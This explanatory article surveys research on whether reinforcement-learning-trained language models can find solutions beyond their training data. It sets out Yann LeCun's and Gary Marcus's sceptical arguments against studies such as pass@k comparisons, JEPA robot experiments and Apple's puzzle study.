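# Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus on whether language models trained by reinforcement learning can go beyond their data

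## How reinforcement learning changes a language model, and what "beyond its data" can mean

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that learn to continue text. Since 2024, AI companies have further trained their strongest models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program marks its answers. Researchers disagree about whether this training can lead a model to solutions that were not in its training data. The two best-known sceptics are Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta for years, argues that such models cannot invent or plan, and that machines need world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argues that LLMs fail on problems unlike those in their training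 data and need symbolic tools such as code or logical search.

### Next-token training and chains of thought

An LLM reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The first stage of training goes through an enormous body of text and, at each position, adjusts the network's parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This produces the base model. The base model writes by drawing a token from its probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating, which researchers call autoregressive generation.

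The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A solution with several unlikely steps is therefore very unlikely. For example, if a model has a one in ten chance of getting each of six steps, it has a one in a million chance of producing the whole solution.

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Base models can produce one if prompted to. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write long ones by default, which they learn to do mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this method builds on the fact that a program can check the outcome of many reasoning tasks. The checker may compare a number with the known answer, run code against unit tests, or pass a proof to a proof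 assistant, so nobody has to supply a worked solution. But *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) points out that the method works only where such a check exists, as in mathematics and competitive programming.

### One training step

In the dominant algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, say 16, and the checker scores each one 0 or 1. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable.

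Suppose one answer in the 16 is right. Subtracting the average score, 1/16 or 0.0625, leaves the right answer with +0.9375 and each wrong one with −0.0625. GRPO then divides these figures by the standard deviation of the group's scores, giving roughly +3.9 and −0.26. This gives a rare success more weight in the update than a common one. If all 16 answers fail, the average and every difference are 0, so the problem contributes no reward signal to the update. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this a zero-advantage group in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

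If the model produces a rare solution with probability p, the solution appears at least once in a group of 16 samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. For p = 0.01 that is about 15%, so the solution appears many times over a long training run. For p = 0.000001 it is about one group in 62,500, so in practice the solution never appears and training cannot reinforce it directly.

It can still become reachable indirectly, because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. In the six-step example above, the model has a one in ten chance of producing each step. If easier problems require the same steps one or two at a time, successes on those are common, and training makes each step more probable. Once each step has a probability of 1/2, the full solution has a probability of 1/64 and appears in about 22% of groups, so the algorithm can reinforce it directly. This arithmetic is idealised,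 since real steps are not independent, but something like this does happen.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, adapted puzzles from an old Flash game into a new programming language, so that they could not have been in any model's training text. On one family of these puzzles, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, solved nothing in 128 attempts per problem, and reinforcement learning with a strict 0-or-1 score did not help. The researchers then trained it with partial credit for each test case passed before returning to the strict score. The model solved under 1% of the problems for about 450 steps, then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Practice on a related family of pattern-matching puzzles also worked as a warm-up, but practice on equally hard puzzles about comparing numbers did not. On one harder family, the model still solved nothing even with partial credit.

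### Generate-and-select, and move 37

Generate-and-select means sampling many candidate answers from a model and keeping the one that a checker or scoring model prefers. It requires no training, so anyone with a checker can draw a thousand answers from a base model and submit the one that passes. Reinforcement learning uses the same selection but also updates the model's parameters with the results, so fewer candidates suffice next time. LeCun regards generate-and-select as a wasteful substitute for planning.

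The standard example of trial and error finding something new is from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to professional commentators, and AlphaGo estimated that a human would have played it about one time in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and "move 37" is now shorthand for a strategy unknown to humans that a program finds through trial and error.

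AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, much as a base model learns to predict text. It then played against versions of itself, and training raised the probability of moves that led to wins. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee.

Several features of Go let self-play go beyond the human games. Every game has a winner, so every game provides a training signal, unlike a group of 16 attempts that all score zero. The opponent improves along with the player, which automatically keeps the difficulty about right. A player has at most 361 places to put a stone, and AlphaGo searched ahead through promising continuations before it moved, so a one-in-10,000 move still had a fair chance of being considered. A hard mathematics problem has no opponent and may return only zeros. Its solution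 may run to thousands of tokens, with tens of thousands of options for each. The analogy between AlphaGo and a reasoning model therefore needs separate evidence.

### Three senses of "beyond its data"

In the weakest sense, a model goes beyond its data when it produces text that does not appear in its training data. Almost any paragraph an LLM writes is new in this way, so this sense doesn't help settle the question.

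In a stronger sense, going beyond the data means finding a solution that the base model would practically never sample. "Practically" is needed because, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?*, the function at a model's output gives every token, and therefore every finite text, some positive probability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines the boundary of a model's capability as the set of problems it can solve at least once under unlimited resampling. Taken literally, that boundary includes every problem with a solution short enough to write down, provided no token is ruled out in advance. Experimenters therefore set a budget, such as 256 or 1,024 attempts, and ask which problems the model can't solve within it.

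In the most demanding sense, a model goes beyond its data when it can solve a new kind of problem, one that requires a method its training never exercised. Marcus's argument from the training distribution concerns this sense. A model trained on one family of puzzles can find solutions to them that its base model would never have sampled, and still fail on a different kind of puzzle.

### Do base models catch up?

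Most direct tests concern the second sense and use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, the base model should catch up with the trained model as k grows.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their reinforcement-trained versions on six mathematics benchmarks, and ran similar comparisons for code and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher in every comparison when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In the researchers' own training run,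 success on the training problems at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Nearly all the problems that a trained model could solve were ones its base model could also solve.

A plausible explanation for the decline is that probabilities sum to one, so when training makes frequent solutions more likely, it makes other text less likely. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the losses on problems where the base model's correct solutions are too rare to appear reliably in a training group. When they don't appear, training can't reinforce them, and they become even less likely.

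Later work supports the view that much of the gain comes from small changes to what the base model already does. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the base model, when given 64 tries, could solve all 29 of the school arithmetic problems that training had "fixed". Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let a base model write answers to 120 competition problems and substituted the trained model's token only where the two models' top choices differed, about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Forcing the base model to open with "Alright", as the trained model always did, was alone enough to recover 35%.

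### What pass@k can and cannot show

A correct final answer does not guarantee correct reasoning, and a model can guess the answer if it has enough tries. The competition problems in these studies often come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked numbers at random would hit the right one within 8,192 tries more than 99.9% of the time. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, describe a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers, on which the base model's pass@k reached 100%. They prefer to count the problems that a model gets right in some minimum share of its attempts. Averaged over five kinds of problem that differed from the training set, the base model got 1.1% of problems right in at least 80% of its attempts, while the model trained with GRPO got 12.0% right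 that often. This is a large gain in reliability, but Yue and colleagues did not dispute that such training makes a model more reliable.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, addressed the guessing problem more directly. They counted an answer only if its chain of thought was also correct, and by that standard the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every k up to 1,024. They used another language model to grade the reasoning and spot-checked its grades by hand.

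However, guessing cannot explain all of the base models' correct answers, and the finding holds up on the benchmarks Yue and colleagues used. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school problems that the base model could solve, and found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 problems. The base models also caught up on programming tasks, where it is almost impossible to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

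A high pass@k means that the k sampled answers usually include a right one, but without a checker nobody can tell which it is. A pass@k of zero shows only that right answers are too rare to turn up in k samples.

### Longer training and controlled experiments

A month after Yue and colleagues' paper, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA responded with *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They suspected that earlier experiments had stuck to a single subject and ended too early for real exploration. They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for much longer and on more varied tasks, periodically resetting the reference copy that keeps the model from drifting. They reported that the model could then solve a wider range of problems, with the largest gains on tasks where the starting model was weak, such as certain puzzles.

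Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on *ProRL*, later compared its models with the starting model question by question, allowing from 1,024 to 16,384 attempts. Across a broad set of questions, longer training lost more solutions than it gained. The second version solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed 175 that the starting model could solve. On one hard graph-colouring task, it got 96% right at the first attempt, compared with 12% before training, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzles, the first version stayed ahead of the starting model even at the largest number of attempts tried.

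Another weakness of benchmarks is that nobody knows exactly what was in the base model's training text. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by building an artificial language from scratch. It has 20 symbols, each of which can expand into one or more longer strings, and a matching string can contract back into its symbol. They trained a small network on random chains of single expansions and contractions. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to reduce a long string to one target symbol, rewarding it only for the right final symbol in a properly formatted answer. Solving the harder problems one step at a time would have taken more than the 256 tokens allowed, so the network had to find shortcuts.

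On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. Because the rules of the language are fully known, the researchers could check every step and see how the model changed during training. At first, training strengthened single contractions. Later, the model began to merge several into one valid step that had never appeared as a step in its training data, and it reused these merged steps on new problems. Training the model only to copy successful answers, without making failed ones less likely, stopped bringing improvement early and left many invalid shortcuts in place. When the base model's training text contained contractions but seldom several in a row, the model never reliably learned to merge them.

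The researchers repeated the central result with Qwen3-4B on the simplification of logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024. This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can go beyond a base model in the second sense. But the starting model was limited partly by length. The small steps would have been enough with more room to write, and training gave the model a shorter way to do something it could already partly do.

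Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the conflicting results. They trained small models on word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning on problems within that range improved accuracy on the first attempt but did not change pass@128, as Yue and colleagues found. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. An answer counted as correct only if its steps were also correct, so lucky guesses do not explain the gains. Standard mathematics benchmarks test material that base models have already seen a great deal of, so reinforcement learning can add little there except reliability.

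A result in *AuXSpec* (November 2026) fits this account. A 27-billion-parameter model learned to turn descriptions of programs into formal specifications. After reinforcement learning, it solved 96.3% of the test problems within 256 attempts, up from 85.7% before. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed 1 that the starting model had solved.

Cai and colleagues also got models past the boundary, by showing them a few worked solutions from a stronger teacher before reinforcement learning. The solutions were for problems at or just past the edge of the models' ability. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the method relied on a teacher, it is weaker evidence for what trial and error can do alone.

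### New kinds of problem

Evidence on the third sense is thinner and less favourable to the models. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Its success rate rose from almost zero to 60–70% on several combinations of features that it had practised only separately. It stayed near zero on motion that was different in kind, such as starting conditions that make a ball repeat its path forever. In *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier set of mathematics problems from some of the same researchers, accuracy also stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy, and models usually failed even to combine two practised skills.

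Studies disagree on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if it has seen no examples of combination. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model individual operations on strings, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to chain them. The model could then form longer chains than it had practised, an ability that next-token training on the same data did not produce. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended chains of arithmetic problems only if the model had already seen some two-part examples, and without them it brought no improvement. Nearly all of these experiments used models of a few billion parameters or fewer and, by the standards of the leading laboratories, very short training. They show that models extend and recombine practised skills far more readily than they develop new methods, but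 they do not establish where that limit lies for the largest systems.

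## LeCun's case that language models cannot invent or plan

LeCun thinks the limit lies in the design of LLMs, so making them larger will not remove it. In March 2025, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, the host of the Big Technology Podcast asked him why models that had memorised so much human knowledge had never connected two facts to make a discovery. LeCun said that LLMs are good at retrieving existing solutions but cannot find new solutions to new problems, and are even worse at working out which questions to ask. He said AI would eventually make such discoveries, but LLMs would at most be the component that turns finished thoughts into language.

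He has since left Meta to build world models at a start-up, AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), and he calls LLMs a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. As the company's executive chairman, he stands to gain if he is right. But he was already making the same arguments at Meta, which was building its own LLMs.

### Compounding error

His best-known argument is a formula from *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture he gave at Harvard. Suppose that each token an LLM writes has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

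P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, this gives 37% for a 100-token answer and about 0.004% for a 1,000-token answer. LeCun wrote on the slide that the problem was not fixable without a major redesign.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on e, for which LeCun gave no measured value. If e were 0.07%, a 1,000-token answer would have an even chance of being correct. It is also unlikely that e is the same at every position. Most tokens in a solution are easy to predict from the ones before, and a few choices decide whether it works, as the token-swapping experiment in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* suggests.

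The formula also assumes that the model can never repair a mistake. Reasoning models often write a wrong step and then correct it. Suppose that at each token, a model that is on track has a 0.01 probability of going wrong, and a model that has gone wrong has a 0.1 probability of getting back on track. The probability that it is on track then settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%, however long the answer gets. LeCun could answer that e should count only the mistakes that the model never repairs. The formula would then hold, but there would no longer be any reason to think that e is as high as 1%, or that longer answers must be worse. Models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning usually do better on hard problems than models that answer at once.

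A model is also more likely to produce a correct answer if a checker can test its attempts. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%, and the checker can pick out the successful one. The gain is even larger if the checker can test partial work. With e = 0.01 and no repair, a model would need about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million tokens, to write a correct 1,000-token answer. If it could check each block of 100 tokens and rewrite the block until it was right, it would need about 2,700 tokens on average. LLMs that voted on every move have completed a million-step Tower of Hanoi puzzle without an error.

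Repeated attempts don't help when the chance of success on a particular problem is practically zero. An average success rate of 1% may mean that a model always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the other 99, in which case 500 attempts at each problem solve no more problems than one attempt. But even where the formula holds, it is an argument about reliability, and a model that is usually wrong can still occasionally find something new.

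### No search inside the model

LeCun's argument about search bears more directly on invention. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google in the journal *Daedalus*, he said that an intelligent machine solves a new problem by searching through possible answers. It needs one component to search and another to check whether a proposed answer is good, whereas an LLM just writes one token after another. LeCun acknowledged that some systems have an LLM write many candidates and a second network choose the best, but he called this "a very primitive form of this kind of search" and said that these systems are "no longer pure LLMs". On the podcast he compared the method to writing a program by generating instructions more or less at random, within the rules of the grammar, and then checking which programs work.

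This is partly a dispute about labels. If a pure LLM is by definition one without search, then the claim that pure LLMs do not search is trivially true, and nothing a model achieves with a checker can count against it. Reasoning models also fit the distinction badly. After reinforcement learning, such a model writes its answer token by token with no second network, so its architecture is as pure as the base model's. Yet it can try one approach in its chain of thought, abandon it and try another, and its parameters reflect a great many selections made during training.

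LeCun also makes a claim about ability, that generating and selecting is too inefficient to solve hard new problems. The comparison with random programs overstates the inefficiency. A random program of any length would practically never pass a set of unit tests, whereas the base models that Yue and colleagues tested solved many programming tasks within a few hundred attempts. But LeCun is right about problems whose solutions are too rare ever to turn up, unless training on easier problems makes those solutions more likely.

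LeCun's own history of the subject suggests why an LLM might be a useful part of a search. He told Manyika that in the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver, on the theory that search can solve any problem whose answers a machine can check. They had not realised that the number of possibilities usually grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A search therefore needs good guesses about where to look. LeCun describes AlphaGo as combining a network that proposes moves with one that evaluates positions, and an LLM with a checker has much the same structure.

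### Reasoning in tokens

LeCun also argues that search should take place in an abstract, continuous space rather than in language. On the podcast he asked listeners to imagine a cube floating in front of them and to turn it 90 degrees about its vertical axis. They could see at once, without words, that it would look the same. In *Learning Abstractions* he gave the example of planets that seem at times to move backwards across the sky. This motion is hard to describe with rules but becomes obvious once one pictures the Earth and the other planets circling the Sun. If great discoveries consist of finding a better representation, a machine confined to sentences might never make them.

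However, LLMs are not confined to sentences in this way. To choose each token, the network computes long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and it can draw on the numbers it computed for earlier tokens. Its internal states are therefore continuous and may be abstract. But it can't postpone choosing a token until it has compared several complete plans. This restriction is serious for a robot that has to move a box, but less so in mathematics and programming, where the answer must be written in symbols before anyone can check it. People often think in images, but that doesn't show that a machine has to.

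LeCun's view has some experimental support. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn taxi directions in New York. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to detour, as one would expect if it had learned the directions but not an accurate map. According to the same article, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, considers "world model" a loose term for whatever current AI lacks and says it is unclear whether an internal model of the physical world would produce general intelligence.

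### The cost of trials

In the Harvard lecture, LeCun complained that reinforcement learning needs "insane amounts of trials", whereas a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours. He advised researchers to abandon it in favour of planning with a world model, and to use it only when a plan does not turn out as predicted, to correct the world model or the component that evaluates outcomes.

Part of the reason is that each attempt teaches the model little. A score of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, even if the attempt was thousands of tokens long. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the average falls to about 0.08 bits. Next-token training, by contrast, provides a correction at every token.

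But the argument is about the time and harm that trials involve, which vary enormously. A model can write a thousand wrong proofs without hurting anyone, which isn't true of a learner driver's crashes. Pretraining also gives a reasoning model a fair chance of success on many problems from the start. AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games against itself, far more than any person could play, but it still went beyond human play. The objection is stronger where trials are slow, dangerous or hard to score, as in medicine.

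LeCun makes a related complaint about training on answers written by experts. He told Manyika that people can ask an endless variety of questions, so training will always miss some, and on these a model that seemed brilliant can suddenly look stupid. His usual example is a sheet of paper held up by both hands. About two years before the podcast, ChatGPT had wrongly described what happens when one hand lets go. When the host tried again in 2025, it answered correctly, and LeCun suggested that someone at OpenAI might have supplied the answer. That is possible, but nobody outside the company can tell without the training data whether a model has learned one answer or the principle behind it. The experiments with artificial languages and newly invented puzzles described earlier avoid this problem, and in them the models did extend what they had practised.

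### A hundred terabytes of text

LeCun's most quoted calculation compares an LLM's training text with what a small child sees. In the version he gave on the podcast, a typical LLM trains on about 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which he rounds to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves together carry about 2 megabytes per second:

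16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The child has therefore taken in about as much data as the LLM, although a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read all that text. According to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), LeCun was still using the comparison in late November 2026 to argue that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

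In the 2024 lecture, LeCun assumed 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each and ten times as much data from the optic nerves as he does now, so the child received about 50 times as much data as the language model. That lead has gone, but his conclusion hasn't changed, so it must rest on what vision contains that text does not. Counting bytes cannot show this, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, while people write text to record what they found worth saying. People born blind also learn to reason and invent without this visual data, though LeCun says the same calculation works for touch.

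The comparison supports a narrower claim, that text is probably a poor way to learn basic facts about the physical world. Babies learn within months that unsupported objects fall and that hidden objects still exist, and writers rarely explain such things. But mathematicians do write down their definitions, methods and results, so the comparison doesn't show that a model trained on text cannot find a new proof. The calculation also leaves out the data that a model produces during reinforcement learning.

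This argument applies to invention only if discovery depends on physical intuition. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind takes roughly that position. According to IT之家, he argues that LLMs lack the creative leap of human genius, and that AI systems should build up intuition in simulated worlds before they derive formulas or write code.

### How a JEPA learns and plans

LeCun's alternative begins with a world model, and the hard part is deciding what it should predict. An LLM can give a probability to each of the 100,000 or so tokens that might come next, but nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible next frame of a video. Most of the detail in a video is also unpredictable. If someone knocks over a cup of water, one can predict that the phone beside it will get wet, but not the exact path of the water.

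A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) avoids predicting such details. One network, the encoder, turns an input into a representation, a long list of numbers. In training on video, the system hides parts of a clip and encodes both the visible parts and the full clip. A second network, the predictor, predicts the representation of the hidden parts from that of the visible ones. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the prediction error, so the encoder learns to keep what helps prediction and drop the rest.

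If the encoder gives the same output for every input, the predictor is always right but the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. One remedy is to produce the target representations with a second encoder whose parameters are a slowly moving average of the first one's, and to stop the training signal from adjusting it directly. Another is to penalise the encoder if its outputs vary too little from one input to the next or if the numbers within each output duplicate one another.

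To plan, the system encodes the present scene and a picture of the goal. It then looks for the actions whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal, by minimising

E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

Here a₁ to a_T are the actions, s is the position of the robot's arm and gripper, z represents the present scene, and P is the outcome that the world model predicts. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. The robot carries out only the first action, then looks at the scene again and makes a new plan.

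### V-JEPA 2's robot results

Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, tried this on real robots in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, froze it, and then trained a predictor of about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video. They tested the system in two laboratories absent from the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory.

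The arm always reached a target position. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It picked up the cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with the box in 65%. Octo, a model that learned by imitating recorded robot movements, scored 15% with the cup and 0% with the box on grasping, and 15% and 10% on picking and placing. In one of the laboratories, the researchers also planned with Cosmos, a world model that generates video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed the pick-and-place task.

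These results support LeCun's claim that predicting representations is a better basis for planning than generating video. They also show that his alternative has much in common with the methods he criticises. To find an action, the system samples 800 candidates, keeps those with the best predicted outcomes, samples again around them and repeats the process ten times. This is a form of generate-and-select, although it improves its candidates each round and judges them by their predicted effects.

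Its errors also compound. Assran and colleagues found that its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend, and they point out that the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. For the pick-and-place task, they had to give the system pictures of two intermediate stages, the object in the gripper and the object near its destination, as well as the final goal, so people had already worked out the outline of the plan. The experiment tests whether a robot can carry out familiar kinds of movement with new objects in a new place, but it doesn't test invention.

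### The 2026 study of text

LeCun's most direct experimental challenge to next-token training came in October 2026. Researchers had noticed that vision and language models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even though they train on different data. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) asked which training method produces this similarity most efficiently. Both list AMI Labs among their affiliations.

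The researchers trained a JEPA with 109 million parameters on text. Each training example paired different descriptions of the same image, so the encoder learned to keep what the descriptions shared and ignore their wording. They then took 1,024 images with captions. For each pair, they found the image's ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model, DINOv2, and the caption's ten nearest neighbours according to the text model, and measured the overlap. Random guessing would score about 0.01. The JEPA scored 0.184, so the two lists shared just under two neighbours in ten. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times larger, scored 0.154. An encoder of the JEPA's size, trained on the same texts to predict the next token, scored 0.111 after 900 million samples. A JEPA scored 0.109 after 21.6 million samples, about 42 times fewer.

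The JEPA had indirect help from images, which makes its comparison with Qwen less impressive. Its texts were grouped by the picture they described, and an image-captioning program had written two of the three texts for each picture. In a smaller test, replacing the program's captions with paraphrases of the original text lowered the score from 0.107 to 0.060. The comparison with next-token training on identical texts doesn't have this weakness and is good evidence that the training method matters.

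Balestriero and LeCun also presented a theorem that, under ideal conditions, JEPAs trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same representation up to a rotation. It assumes that the training problem has only one solution, apart from rotations. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, shows that this assumption usually fails in the simplest case, where both descriptions in a pair fully determine the same scene. So many different encoders then get a perfect training score that two of them may have nothing in common. Real captions describe only part of a scene, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiments either, though Li accepts their results as evidence about which training pairs work best. Xu (2026), in *Good Views Are Not Enough*, gives further counterexamples for JEPAs that avoid collapse by pushing their representations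 towards a bell-curve distribution, as those in the experiments did.

The study measures whether two models represent the same things as similar. It does not test whether models can solve new problems. Its theory also leaves out JEPAs that predict the effects of actions, the kind LeCun wants to use for planning.

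## Marcus's case that reasoning models fail outside their training data, and Apple's puzzle study

Unlike LeCun, who objects to the design of LLMs, Marcus objects to how neural networks in general extend what they have learned. In his June 2025 essay *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, he wrote that networks can generalise within the range of their training data, but that "their generalizations tend to break down outside that distribution". He has argued this since 1998, and it is the central theme of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001).

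In one of Marcus's early examples, a small network learned to copy binary numbers. Every number in its training data was even and so ended in 0. When Marcus gave the network an odd number, it still put a 0 at the end, because nothing in its training had strengthened the connections that would produce a final 1. A person would have seen at once that the output should equal the input.

Infants can do something similar. In a 1999 experiment published in *Science*, Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of made-up sentences such as "ga ti ga". The infants reacted differently to new sentences with the same pattern, such as "wo fe wo", than to sentences that broke it, such as "wo fe fe". Standard networks of the time could not extend the pattern to syllables that weren't in their training data. Marcus concluded that minds use something like the variables of algebra, so that a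 rule such as "the third item repeats the first" holds for any item, familiar or not. He therefore favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols such as computer code, logic or databases of facts.

### Why he expects reasoning models to hit the same limit

Marcus regards reasoning models as one more effort to rescue LLMs from an inherent weakness, even though these models are trained on their own attempts as well as on human text. He writes about "inference-time compute", meaning the computation spent on long chains of thought, and does not discuss reinforcement learning by name. But his argument easily extends to it. If this training only widens the range of problems a network has handled, the network will still fail on problems outside that range.

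He also cites Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, who found that a model's chain of thought does not always match how it reaches its answer. Kambhampati told him that reasoning models learn to "approximate the unfolding of an algorithm" over longer and longer stretches. Such an approximation can look like mastery on small problems and fail on larger ones. In an earlier essay, *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, Marcus had already noted that OpenAI's o1 scored lower as problems grew, and that in some tests, changing the names in a problem could shift results by about 10%.

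Marcus's argument is hard to test because it is difficult to know where a model's training distribution ends. Without the training data, we can't tell whether a model succeeded because it had seen similar examples or failed because it hadn't. Apple's study appealed to Marcus because its puzzles could get harder while their rules stayed the same.

### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, varied the size, N, of their puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, N disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, and the solver has to move the whole stack to another peg. The solver may move only one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. To move N disks, the solver moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, then moves the N − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of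 moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. That is 255 moves for 8 disks, 1,023 for 10 and 1,048,575 for 20.

In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers swap sides along a line by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. In Blocks World, the solver restacks N blocks in a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

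The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. An attempt failed if it included even one illegal move, but a solution did not have to be the shortest possible.

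Apple's researchers found three ranges of difficulty. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better, even when the ordinary models could spend the same number of tokens on repeated attempts. On large ones, both scored almost zero, so reasoning training had raised the difficulty at which the models failed but had not prevented the failure. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude's reasoning mode solved just under 80% of puzzles with 7 disks and almost none with 8.

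As puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought, but near the point of collapse they wrote shorter ones, even though most of their token budget was unused. The researchers took this as a sign of a basic limit on how much extra computation can help such models. They also put a solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

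The same thing happened with Checker Jumping, but that comparison is weaker evidence because the prompt's procedure was a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends, so the model still had to find the solution. The Tower of Hanoi procedure leaves no choices to make. Marcus called it "truly embarrassing" that LLMs could not reliably solve the Tower of Hanoi, which Herbert Simon had solved with AI in 1957.

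### Output limits

The most popular rebuttal was Opus and Lawsen's *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote for Alex Lawsen. It argued that a model may know how to solve a puzzle and still be unable to print every move, so the study had mistaken a limit on output for a failure of reasoning. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus called the rebuttal "an error-ridden joke". Lawsen had meant it partly as a joke, but other critics made the same objection seriously.

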